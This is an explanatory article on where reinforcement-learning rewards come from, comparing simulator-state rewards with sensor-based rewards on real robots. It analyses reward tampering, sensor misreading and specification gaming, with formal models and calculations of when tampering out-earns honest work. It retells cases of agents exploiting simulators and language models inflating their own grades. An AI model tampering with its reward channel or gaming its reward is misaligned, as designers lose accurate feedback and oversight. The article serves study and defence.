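# Rewards Read from Simulator State and Rewards Read from Real-World Sensors

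## Where does the reward come from in a simulator and on a real robot?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error, guided only by a numerical score called the *reward*. At each step, the agent receives an *observation*, such as a camera image or the angles of a robot's joints, and picks an *action*, such as a small movement of the gripper. The world changes in response, and the agent receives a reward. The *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions, now usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to collect more reward over time. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) write the quantity to maximise as the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_{t+1}$, where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, a number a little below one, makes later rewards count for less.

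The *state* of the world is its full condition, including where every object is, how fast it is moving, and which objects are touching. An observation usually contains only part of the state. For example, a camera above a table captures an image but doesn't directly measure where the objects on the table are.

Someone has to build the system that produces the reward, which textbook diagrams show only as an arrow from the world to the agent. In a simulator, this system is normally a few lines of code that read the simulated world's variables. On a physical robot, it is some combination of sensors, software and people, and the robot may be able to affect all of them. An agent that learns from a reward can end up increasing it without doing the task, and the ways it can do this depend on where the reward comes from.

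### A block, a bin and a formula

Take a robot arm that must put a block into an open bin. A simulator stores the position of every object and updates it as the simulated physics runs. *Simulator state* is the full set of variables stored in this way. Let $(x, y, z)$ be the centre of the block and $(x_b, y_b, z_b)$ the centre of the bin's floor. Let $h$ be half the block's height, $w$ the sideways room that the block has inside the bin, and $\epsilon$ a small tolerance. A reward for the task is then

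$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |x - x_b| \le w,\ |y - y_b| \le w \text{ and } |z - z_b - h| \le \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In one task from ManiSkill, a library of simulated robot tasks, an arm has to place a ball of 2 cm radius in a shallow bin. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.place_sphere* checks for success by subtracting the bin's position from the ball's. The horizontal offset may be at most 5 mm, and the height must be within 5 mm of where a resting ball would sit. The ball must also be nearly still and not held by the gripper. A graded version of the reward, which gives the agent feedback before its first success, rises as the gripper nears the ball, grasps it and leaves it at rest in the bin, up to a maximum of 13. Every term comes from positions, speeds and contacts that the simulator already stores.

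Rewards in current research code are often even cruder. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026), the simulated reward for grasping a bottle turns on when the bottle's height reaches 0.25 m, and a lightbulb counts as screwed in once its total rotation exceeds one full turn. The same conditions define success at evaluation.

The reward code and the policy can have different inputs. In the ManiSkill task, the policy receives the ball's exact position only in a mode meant for state-based learning. In the camera modes, it has to find the ball in small images, while the reward code still reads the coordinates. State that is available in training but not from the deployed robot or any real measuring device is called *privileged state*. A finished policy does not need a reward to act, so *sim-to-real transfer*, which means running a policy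 trained in simulation in the physical world, does not require a physical reward. However, as Lin and colleagues point out, a method that needs the ground-truth state for its reward rules out further fine-tuning after deployment.

In simulation, whether the hand is holding an object is a yes-or-no value that the software computes from simulated contacts. According to a comment in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.humanoid.humanoid_pick_place*, some people work this out in reality by checking whether the gripper can close fully. That check only infers a grasp, because a gripper jammed for some other reason would also fail to close fully.

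### What would compute the same number in a laboratory?

With the same arm, block and bin on a real table, the formula still makes sense because the block has a position, but no variable $x$ stores that position for code to read. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) says that a reward can be simple to program in simulation, where ground-truth state is available, but is much harder in an ordinary room, where the robot must get the reward from its own sensor readings.

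The *true reward* is the score the designer intends, based on what actually happened to the block. The *observed reward* is the number the learning algorithm receives. The *reward channel* is everything between the state of the world and that number, and on a real table it has physical parts.

The most direct solution is to keep the formula and measure the coordinates. An engineer could glue reflective markers to the block and the bin, set motion-capture cameras around the table and feed the reconstructed positions into the code. The cameras track the markers, so the code gets the block's correct position only while the markers stay on the block, the cameras can see them and nobody disturbs the calibration.

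Roboticists have tried many devices of this kind, and Lin and colleagues list several. One group put an inertial sensor on a door handle, so that the handle's angle showed whether the door had opened. Another placed the relevant objects on scales. A third had a second robot arm, covered with a cloth, hold the object rigidly, so that its gripper's position gave the object's position. A scale under the bin would be an inexpensive option for the block task, but it would register weight from any source. Instrumentation takes time and money for each new task, and it works poorly for rope, cloth or food, where every part of the object would need its own sensor. Most of the earlier projects therefore had it only during training.

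A camera doesn't need to be attached to the block. The engineer photographs the block in the bin once, and software compares each new camera image with that photograph. The reward measures how closely the two images match, so it depends on the lighting, the lens, the camera's mounting and the comparison rule as well as on the block.

Lin and colleagues proposed giving a positive reward only if the current observation is identical to the goal observation. In a continuous world that almost never happens, so they relied on relabelling. After an attempt, the algorithm takes a recorded step and replaces the original goal with the image the robot actually reached, so the step counts as a success. This is valid because the robot's goal does not affect how the world responds to an action. With this reward and a camera that also records depth, a robot learned to push a rope into a given shape. Across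 their experiments, the method performed about as well as one that computed rewards from the ground-truth state.

They are this strict because they consider a *false positive*, a reward given when the task is not done, more harmful than a *false negative*, a reward withheld when it is. When they flipped rewards at random in a simple arm-reaching task, the agent coped with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as false positives increased. They argue that a false positive draws the policy towards a state where the task is not done, whereas a false negative only slows learning as long as some other successful state is still rewarded. The experiment is probably milder than the case they reason about, because random flips can occur in any state, while a faulty camera set-up rewards the *same* wrong state every time the robot returns to it.

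Exact matching avoids false positives only if each image corresponds to one state of the world, as the paper assumes. With a single camera, that assumption can easily fail, for instance when the bin's wall hides the part of the table that matters.

Most current work uses a looser test, a success classifier, which is a neural network that takes an image and outputs a score for whether the task is complete. It is the simplest kind of *reward model*, a trained network that produces reward from images, video or text. Zhu and colleagues used a version in which the user supplies pictures of the finished task and the network learns to tell them apart from pictures of failure. Training unattended, with one colour camera as its only sensory input, a three-fingered robot hand learned to turn a valve in 17 hours and to slide beads along an abacus row in 5. The learned reward required more data than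 the true reward. On a simulated repositioning task, with object positions as the policy's input and a reset after each attempt, learning took roughly 700,000 samples with the learned reward and 200,000 with the true one.

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) take the reward from an image classifier. To collect training data, an operator steers the arm by hand for about five minutes, producing some 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. The classifier generally exceeds 95 percent accuracy on an evaluation set, and the team adds examples where it finds false positives or false negatives. *PAKT* (2026) uses a similar method for assembly tasks such as inserting a peg or a memory module, with one classifier per task and a reward of 1 whenever the score passes 0.85. *WoVR+* (2026), which uses a learned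 world model as its simulator, also takes its reward from image classifiers. It latches the reward once the classifier detects success, so a single frame misclassified as success can determine the reward for the rest of the attempt.

For the block task, a classifier measures how closely the current image resembles an operator's pictures of blocks in bins. The channel now includes the camera, the network's weights, the threshold and the choice of examples. An accuracy of 95 percent holds for images that a human operator produced, but a policy in training will produce different ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, similarly notes that a pretrained model's accuracy on existing records does not ensure that it will be a reliable reward source once optimisation drives the policy into new states. Another survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), adds that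 a reward may improve a policy without faithfully representing progress on the task.

A person can also watch and press a button when the block is in the bin. The button press records the person's judgment, so the reward depends on their view of the block (live or on video), their attention, their understanding of the instructions, and the button and its software.

Recent robotics work still relies on human labels for reward. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained a robot at the company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso, basing the reward on a success-or-failure label for each attempt. The robot loses one point for every step, plus a large fixed amount if the attempt fails, so a quick success scores best. For evaluation, human raters judged each attempt on several quality measures, which the team combined into a single success label.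 The team lists its reliance on human labelling for reward feedback as a limitation.

People still judge tasks such as shirt folding because there is no obvious formula for how well a shirt is folded. *Physical AI* contrasts an object's distance, which software can compute from stored positions, with cleanliness, which requires other evidence. The block in the bin is an easy case, chosen because a formula for it exists.

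### Tampering, misreading and gaming

An agent can score well without doing what the designer wanted in three different ways, and the block task has an example of each.

*Tampering* means acting on the reward channel so that the observed reward differs from the true reward. Suppose the laboratory uses motion capture, and the arm scrapes the markers off the block and drops them into the bin. The system reports the markers' position correctly, so the formula returns 1 even though the block is still on the table. Knocking a camera out of position so that the block appears to be inside the bin would also be tampering.

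*Misreading* is an error by a sensor or judge that benefits the agent, when the agent has not altered the sensor or judge. Suppose the reward comes from a classifier that uses images from a camera at the side of the table. The arm sets the block down just behind the bin rather than in it, and the block's top edge shows above the rim. The image resembles the operator's pictures of success, so the classifier outputs success, even though the arm has not changed the camera or the classifier.

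*Gaming* means scoring well on a correctly measured reward function that fails to express what the designer wanted. The formula above uses only coordinates, so an arm that lowers the block into the bin and never lets go collects a reward of 1 at every step. The measurements are correct, but the designer wanted the arm to leave the block there. ManiSkill's condition that the gripper must have released the ball closes this gap, but others remain, such as the lack of a penalty for smashing a cup on the way. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats such gaps as normal. It distinguishes the true reward from a proxy reward that the agent optimises instead, on the grounds that the true one is in practice too complex to codify exactly.

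We can sort most cases by imagining that the measuring equipment is restored to its original condition and the reading is taken again, with the block and the arm left where they are. With the markers back on the block, the reward drops to 0, so the arm had tampered with the equipment. With the block behind the bin, the restored camera gives the same wrong answer as before, so this is a misreading. With the gripper holding the block inside the bin, even a perfect instrument would return 1, so the formula is wrong.

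In some cases, tampering and misreading differ only slightly, and the label matters little. If the gripper hovers in front of the lens and the classifier happens to output success, this counts as misreading, because restoring the camera would not help while the gripper stays there. If the gripper leaves a smear of grease on the lens, it counts as tampering.

None of the definitions includes intent. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior came before a reward, so if a robot's elbow accidentally hits a camera mount and a reward happens to follow, the robot becomes slightly more likely to hit it again. It is a separate question what an agent would do if it *knew* it could increase its reward by tampering.

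Each problem also needs a different fix. The designer responds to gaming by rewriting the reward function. A better sensor or more examples will help with misreading, so Luo's team collects extra images of false positives. Neither fix does much about tampering, because the arm can knock an accurate camera out of place as easily as a poor one. The engineer has to put the equipment out of the arm's reach or assume *secure feedback*, meaning that the agent's actions cannot make the observed reward differ from the true one.

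## Why can an agent not tamper with a reward read from simulator state?

A simulated robot arm can't tamper with its reward because its actions can't change the code that computes the reward. They change only the variables of the simulated world, which the reward code reads from outside the simulation, so the arm has no marker to scrape off or camera to knock. The simulator therefore provides the secure feedback that an engineer in a laboratory has to build or assume.

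In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, the agent also cannot interfere with how its reward is determined. That fits a simulator well, but it cannot represent what has gone wrong when a real robot turns its sensor to face the wall.

### The standard model has only one reward

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP consists of a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $r(s, a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A textbook chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, uses a pick-and-place robot arm as an example. The actions are motor voltages, the states are joint angles and velocities, and the reward might be +1 for each object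 picked up and placed.

An action affects which state comes next and is one of the inputs to $r$. The arm can therefore earn more or less by acting differently, but it cannot change the function $r$ or alter the value of $r(s, a)$ that it receives. The chapter treats the computation of reward as external to the agent because it defines the task, and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a convention about where to draw the line between agent and environment, and it doesn't establish what a robot can physically change. The chapter also places a robot's motors and sensing hardware in the environment, and a robot can plainly damage those.

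An MDP can describe a broken sensor if we include the sensor's orientation in the state and let $r$ be whatever the sensor reports. Turning the sensor may then be the optimal policy. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) makes this point about ordinary learning algorithms, which treat the corrupted signal as the reward and optimise it successfully. To call this a failure, we need a second reward function to judge it by, and an MDP has only one.

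The term "secure feedback" comes from *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020), which argues that standard formulations take it for granted. The paper distinguishes it from *accurate feedback*, the assumption that the supplied reward represents what the designer wants. Gaming happens when feedback is inaccurate, and tampering happens when it is insecure. Reading the reward from simulator state makes feedback secure, but the reward function can still misrepresent what the designer wants.

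### Adding a second reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, added the missing piece. Their *corrupt reward MDP* is a tuple

$$\langle S, A, \mathcal{R}, T, \dot{R}, C \rangle.$$

$S$, $A$ and $T$ are as before, except that the sets must be finite. $\mathcal{R}$ is a finite set of possible reward values between 0 and 1. $\dot{R}(s)$ is the true reward in state $s$, and $C$ is the *corruption function*, which takes a state and a true reward and returns the number that the agent observes. The observed reward is therefore

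$$\hat{R}(s) = C(s, \dot{R}(s)).$$

Where the channel works properly, $C(s, x) = x$. The paper gives the example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading, so $C(\text{shower}, x) = 1$ for every $x$. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which $C(s, x) = x$ in every state.

In this model, reward depends only on the state, so an action can corrupt it only by leading to a state where the reward channel is faulty, such as one where the sensor points the wrong way. The model still covers rewards that depend on actions, because the state can include a record of the last action. Everitt and colleagues use "corruption" more broadly than "tampering". Their corruption function covers hijacked channels (tampering), faulty sensors (misreading) and badly specified rewards (gaming).

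Kumar and colleagues extended the idea to feedback other than rewards. Their *corrupt feedback MDP* is the tuple

$$(S, A, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{K}, p, f, r, \gamma, c).$$

Here $p$ is the probability distribution of the starting state, $f$ is the transition function, $r(s, a)$ is the true reward function and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of queries that the agent may submit, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of possible answers, and $c$ is the corruption function. At step $t$, in state $S_t$, the agent takes an action $A_t$ and submits a query $K_t$. A feedback provider, which may be a program or a person, works out the answer $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$, where $\delta$ is called the feedback function. The agent receives

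$$\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}).$$

Ordinary rewards are the case where the query is the action just taken and $\delta = r$. Feedback is secure if $c$ always returns $D_{t+1}$ unchanged. Because $c$ depends on $S_{t+1}$, the state after the action, an action can corrupt the feedback about itself.

Kumar and colleagues deliberately leave the feedback function $\delta$ out of the tuple because they separate two uses of reward in an MDP, evaluating the agent and training it. The task designer fixes $r$, which measures how well the agent did and which the agent cannot influence. Training uses feedback from $\delta$, which the agent's designer chooses. This feedback might include rewards, demonstrations or advice, and the agent may be able to influence what it receives.

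In a simulator, the same code can define the true reward function and compute the reward used in training, as the height threshold does in the bottle-grasping task. A designer can try to train on the true reward function in a laboratory too, but the robot may be able to change the function's output before it reaches the learning algorithm.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge an awkward feature of the model. The function $c$ is fixed before anyone chooses $\delta$, yet the damage an action does depends on the kind of feedback used. For example, turning a counting sensor ruins a reward based on the count but doesn't affect a person watching the bin. The modeller has to encode these differences in the state by hand. Partly for this reason, the group prefers REALab, a simulated platform in which feedback passes through objects that the agent can push around.

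### A sensor that the arm can turn

Suppose a sensor above the bin counts blocks as they arrive, and the reward at each step is the number it counts. An honest policy delivers 0.4 blocks per step on average. A tampering policy delivers no blocks but spends its first 2 steps turning the sensor towards a flickering lamp, after which the sensor reports 1 block per step.

Over 10 steps, the honest policy's true and observed rewards are both 4. The tampering policy has a true reward of 0 and an observed reward of 8, one for each of the last 8 steps.

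If the task lasts $H$ steps, with $H$ at least 2, the observed rewards are $0.4H$ for honesty and $H - 2$ for tampering. Tampering pays when

$$H - 2 > 0.4H, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad H > \frac{2}{0.6} = \frac{10}{3}.$$

| Steps | Honest policy, true and observed | Tampering policy, observed | Tampering policy, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 0 |
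| 10 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

Honest work still earns more reward over three steps, but tampering earns more over four. More generally, suppose honest work earns $h$ per step, the altered sensor reports $g > h$ per step, and altering it takes $k$ steps. Tampering then earns more in a task of $H$ steps when $H > gk/(g - h)$. Bolting the sensor down so that turning it takes 20 steps raises the threshold to about 33 steps. This removes the incentive to tamper in shorter tasks, but not in longer ones.

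If the reward code instead counts blocks by reading their coordinates from simulator state, the honest policy earns $0.4H$ and the tampering policy earns 0, so tampering gives no advantage at any horizon. Neither $k$ nor $g$ appears in this comparison, so it doesn't matter how easily the sensor turns or how large a number it shows. If the simulated world contains a sensor, the arm can still turn it, but this only wastes two steps.

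*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves a related result for tampering that needs no preparation. It assumes that the agent can always take an action that produces the maximum observed reward of 1, while honest actions produce at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. Taking an honest action even once then lowers the expected return from that step by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, because the agent can at best collect the maximum reward on every later step. Tampering is therefore optimal for every discount factor, including zero, where only the next reward counts.

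In the sensor example, tampering takes two steps of preparation, so whether it has a higher return than honest behavior depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. If the task continues forever, the honest policy has a return of $0.4/(1-\gamma)$ and the tampering policy $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$, so tampering has the higher return once $\gamma$ exceeds $\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.63. Discount factors are usually a little below one, well above this threshold.

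These calculations compare the scores of two policies, but they don't show that a learning algorithm will find the higher-scoring one. An arm that never touches the sensor during training cannot learn from experience that turning it raises the score. Uesato and colleagues note that whether a system tampers depends on its capability as well as its incentives.

### Can the agent work out the true reward?

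Everitt and colleagues proved that, in general, an agent can't notice that the lamp is fooling the sensor, even if it is built to pursue the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence.

They measure performance by *regret*. For a fixed starting state and number of steps $t$, let $G(\mu, \pi)$ be the expected total true reward that policy $\pi$ collects in world $\mu$. The regret of $\pi$ in $\mu$ is the highest expected total that any policy could collect there, minus $G(\mu, \pi)$. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, so let $\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi)$ be the highest regret of $\pi$ across the class $\mathcal{M}$ of worlds it might face.

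Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and $\mathcal{M}$ allows every true reward function in combination with every corruption function. The *no-free-lunch theorem* then states that for every policy $\pi$,

$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi) \ge \frac{1}{2} \max_{\check{\pi}} \text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check{\pi}).$$

In its worst case, then, even the best policy has at least half the regret of the worst policy.

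The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where the true reward in each state is $1 - \dot{R}(s)$ and the corruption function is $C^-(s, x) = C(s, 1 - x)$. The two reversals cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves identically. If it collects a true total of $G$ over $t$ steps in the original world, it collects $t - G$ in the mirror world.

Let $G_{\max}$ and $G_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the original world. The agent's regret is $G_{\max} - G$ in the original and $G - G_{\min}$ in the mirror. The two regrets add up to $G_{\max} - G_{\min}$ whatever the agent does, so at least one is at least half of that. Applying this to the world where $G_{\max} - G_{\min}$ is largest gives the theorem.

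We can check this with the sensor, using only the honest and tampering policies over 10 steps. In the mirror world, the designer wants the blocks kept out of the bin, so the sensor gives the opposite of the true reward until the arm turns it. The honest policy earns a true reward of 4 in the original world and 6 in the mirror, while the tampering policy earns 0 and 10. In both worlds, the sensor gives 4 for the honest policy and 8 for the tampering policy. The honest policy therefore has a regret of 0 in the original world and 4 in the mirror, and the tampering policy has a regret of 4 and 0. An agent that chooses between them by tossing a coin has an expected regret of 2 in each world, half of the worst possible.

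We dismiss the mirror world because we know what the bin is for, and that knowledge doesn't come from the reward. Everitt and colleagues explain the problem with the robot in the shower. Standing there to collect maximum reward is a bad choice if the shower corrupts the reading, but baking cakes instead is a bad choice if the shower reward is real and the cake reward is corrupt. Without further information, the robot has no way to choose.

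So observed reward alone cannot identify the task unless we assume something about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues say this isn't surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. The theorem does not rule out learning from imperfect sensors, but any success must rest on some assumption about how they fail.

Everitt and colleagues also considered worlds in which only a limited number of states are corrupt, the agent can move around freely, and high true rewards are common. Even under these natural assumptions, there are classes of worlds where an agent that uses probability theory to maximise expected true reward does almost as badly as possible in the long run. The agent learns about a state's reward only while in that state, so nothing ever contradicts an inflated reading.

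The situation improves if the agent can learn about a state's reward from other states, for instance through a person's evaluation or a story. Suppose at most $q$ states are corrupt. The agent can recover the true reward if it can get a reading on each state from one state it knows is not corrupt, or from more than $2q$ others, in which case a majority vote is enough.

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, instead assumed that the true reward changes gradually between similar states, while corrupt readings differ sharply from those of similar states. In a small grid world, rewards rose towards a goal square, but two corner squares reported 11 instead of their true 6. An agent trained on the raw readings earned a true reward of 48. When an algorithm flagged the suspicious readings and replaced them with cautious estimates,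 the agent earned 64, the same as one trained on true rewards, though it took about 1.8 times as many episodes. The designer must define similarity between states, and the algorithm would not flag a sensor that drifted gradually enough.

The agent needs none of this when its reward is read from simulator state, because the designer already knows that the channel returns the coded reward unchanged, which rules out the mirror world.

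### Where the reward code runs

The policy's only output is a list of numbers, such as target joint angles, which the physics software uses to move the simulated objects. The simulated world contains no object that corresponds to the reward code, so the policy cannot edit that code by moving objects unless a bug in the simulator lets simulated events interfere with the surrounding program.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) represents such cases as diagrams, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it can affect. Influencing a variable can help an agent get reward only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to the reward. In the simulator, the path runs from the action through the block's position to the reward. The laboratory has an additional path through the sensor's orientation.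 The reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer, so a sufficiently capable robot might have a path to that as well. These diagrams can rule out an incentive to tamper but can't establish one, because an arrow only means that an influence is possible.

The agent cannot tamper with this reward, whatever its character or knowledge. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* points out that an agent may know everything about how its reward is computed, since the agent's boundary marks the limit of its control, not of its knowledge. A simulated arm that knew every line of the reward code still could not change it. If we trained the same network with the same algorithm in a laboratory, with a sensor it could turn, tampering would earn more reward in any task longer than three steps.

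Engineers can copy some of this isolation in the physical world. Kumar and colleagues observe that robots often work in an area physically separated from the machines that calculate their rewards, and they compare this to computer security. The sensor is harder to isolate because it has to register what happens in the workspace. Glass can protect a camera from being knocked, but a robot arm can still block its view.

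Africa and Ting ran an experiment that changed only the source of the reward. They trained two small language models on tasks such as summarising a news article in one sentence, and had the models grade their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models received the same prompts and still graded themselves, but the reward came from an external score. The models overrated their summaries in both conditions, but the average grade exceeded the measured accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, compared with about 0.55 when it wasn't. Writing down a high grade is far easier than turning a sensor, so the experiment provides little evidence about how readily a robot would discover physical tampering.

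Changing the environment can also help after training. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that simple hardening of the test environment cut language-model agents' exploit rate by 87.7 percent without reducing their task success.

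## Can an agent still cheat inside a simulator?

Reading the reward from simulator state keeps an agent from altering the measurement, but the agent can still score high without doing the task. The reward formula or the simulated physics may be wrong. Some newer simulators store no state for the reward code to read. In software tasks, the agent may have access to the program that checks the result.

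### A correct reading of the wrong quantity

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised their builders. In one, Batra and colleagues wanted a simulated humanoid robot to discover as many ways of moving forward as it could. Their algorithm rewarded new behaviour and sorted gaits by the share of time each foot spent on the ground, which a simulator can report exactly.

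Simulated walkers normally start again when the torso drops below a set height. One team removed that rule to see what would happen, and the robot fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet in almost no contact with the ground. The team had assumed that zero foot contact was impossible, since walking without the feet touching the ground made no sense.

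The readings were correct, because the feet were off the ground. The mistake was assuming that every foot-contact value would correspond to a way of walking. An earlier evolutionary algorithm had found much the same loophole with a six-legged robot, which flipped upside down and moved quickly without using its feet.

This is a mild case of gaming, since the team had asked for variety and was curious about the result. Dharna and colleagues instead group it with agents that exploit bugs in a physics engine, but they identify no bug. A real robot could presumably also drag itself along by its hips, though less smoothly.

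A benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II gives a plainer example with an ordinary task reward. Samvelyan and colleagues rewarded teams of simulated soldiers for every health or shield point the enemy lost. One enemy race has shields that grow back. The trained teams stopped short of killing these enemies, let their shields recover and attacked them again. The software counted every lost point correctly, but the soldiers could earn reward from the same shield repeatedly.

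### Physics that exists only in the software

Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned reward by staying hidden and the seekers by finding them. Over many rounds, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls.

The seekers eventually learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the software let agents apply force to themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground. The hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner of the playground at just the right angle, it passed through the wall and out of the game.

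A seeker that arrived on a box had really found the hiders, so the reward was correct for the simulator's state. In the notation of a Markov decision process, the reward function $r$ and the reading of it were fine, but the transition function $T$ was faulty because it allowed a move that would be impossible on a real floor.

Faults like this can also lie in the software around the simulated world. In another StarCraft II experiment, the rewards rose and the researchers thought training was going to plan. When they watched the agents play, they found the soldiers running out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought fairly well, so the victories were real even though the agents had learned only to hand over control.

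In robotics, such an exploit usually results in a useless policy. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* is an essay by a researcher whose simulated cheetah is on DeepMind's list of similar cases. It points out that the difference between simulator and reality prevents some of the most exploitative behaviour. For example, a robot that had learned in simulation to surf on boxes would just stand on a box in the real world.

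Simulation also prevents some exploits that are possible in the physical world. In a case from 2002 that Dharna and colleagues retell, Bird and Layzell ran an evolutionary algorithm on a physical circuit board and scored each circuit on how well it produced a steady 25 kHz signal. They had deliberately left out the capacitors that normally set the timing. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly. The board's wiring was acting as an aerial, and the circuit was amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The resulting signal looked steady over the 2 milliseconds that the scoring program sampled. This exploit would not have worked in an ordinary circuit simulator, because the simulator would not have included the computers.

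### Simulators that generate video

Writing a simulator that matches a particular workbench is difficult, so roboticists increasingly train one instead. This trained simulator, called a *world model*, is a network that predicts what will happen next from the current situation and the robot's actions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that world models in robotics are now mostly video generators, which predict camera images.

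A video generator has no variable for a block's position, so when a block appears to be in a bin, there is no stored value to check the picture against. The reward has to come from the picture, usually through an image classifier. The classifier can make mistakes, as it can on real video, but the generated video can also be wrong.

Ha and Schmidhuber encountered this problem in 2018, in an example that Dharna and colleagues include. They trained a world model on the video game Doom, then trained a small controller entirely inside the model. In some attempts, the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever shooting. When a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it fade away. This trick doesn't work in the real game. The controller also had access to the model's internal variables, which gave it more to exploit than a player gets from the screen.

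Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, the predecessor of *WoVR+*, use a world model to improve robot policies that have already learned from human demonstrations. In their benchmark experiments, training runs as follows:

1. The existing policy attempts the tasks outside the world model, and the team records 1,500 attempts for each group of ten tasks.
2. The team trains a video generator on the recordings. It learns to predict the next frames from the first frame, a few recent frames and the robot's actions. The team then freezes it.
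3. The policy receives a recorded image and outputs a short run of actions. The generator produces the frames that should follow.
4. The policy responds to the generated frames with more actions, and the generator continues from its own output. Researchers call such an attempt *imagined*.
5. An image classifier scores the generated frames. The reward is 1 if it puts the probability of success at 0.5 or more, and 0 otherwise.
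6. The learning algorithm compares a group of imagined attempts. It strengthens the actions in attempts that scored above the group's average and weakens the others.
7. After a first phase of training, the improved policy makes 1,000 more attempts outside the world model. The team refines the generator with these recordings, and training resumes from step 3.

Errors build up in step 4 because each new set of frames depends on earlier generated ones. They also grow as the policy improves and starts to act in ways the recordings don't cover. The generator may then show a gripper lifting an object that a real gripper would have missed, and the policy collects a reward for it. Researchers call these errors *hallucinations*.

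The comparison in step 6 can give one false success a great deal of influence. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, who build on *WoVR*, calculate what they call the advantage of attempt $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s},$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation. A positive $A_i$ strengthens the actions. Suppose a group has eight imagined attempts, all of which would fail in reality, but the generator shows one of them succeeding. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, so $\bar{R} = 0.125$ and $s \approx 0.354$. The false success gets an advantage of about 2.47, and the other seven get about −0.35 each. The update therefore pushes the policy towards the one attempt that the generator got wrong.

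Even so, this kind of training improved policies when the teams tested them outside the world model:

| Experiment | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| *WoVR*, LIBERO benchmark, four groups of tasks | 40.5% | 69.5% |
| *WoVR*, Franka robot arm, three tasks | 51.1% | 80.0% |
| *WoVR*, Piper robot arm, three tasks | 15.5% | 28.9% |
| *HaWMPO*, LIBERO benchmark, three groups of tasks | 48.7% | 63.7% |
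| *HaWMPO*, G1 robot, two tasks | 67.5% | 80.0% |

LIBERO, which stands in for reality in these experiments, is itself a simulated benchmark. The G1 result comes from 40 attempts per policy, with 27 successes before training and 32 after. The gains suggest that many of the imagined successes were genuine.

The training curves in *WoVR* also show the effect of the false ones. During the first phase, the success rate inside the world model could keep rising while the rate outside it lagged. The two rates agreed better after the generator's update in step 7. The source of the new recordings mattered more than their number. On two groups of tasks, a generator trained on 2,500 attempts by the original policy led to 77.5 percent success. When 1,000 of the 2,500 attempts came from the improved policy, success reached 82.5 percent.

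Chen and colleagues tried to detect the hallucinations instead. They compared generated clips with recordings of the same actions, and trained a second network to estimate how far a clip departs from what would really happen. They tested it on 50 clips, 18 of which human annotators had marked as hallucinated. Given one hallucinated clip and one accurate clip, the detector gave the hallucinated one the worse score about 94 percent of the time. A standard measure of image quality did so only 31 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, so the hallucinated clips in this small sample tended to look better than the accurate ones.

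The detector's score $H$, between 0 and 1, reduces the reward from $R$ to $(1 - \alpha H)R$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with eight attempts, shrinking the only nonzero reward shrinks the group's mean and standard deviation in the same proportion, so the false success keeps its advantage of 2.47 unless the penalty removes the reward completely. The penalty makes a difference when the group contains other successes.

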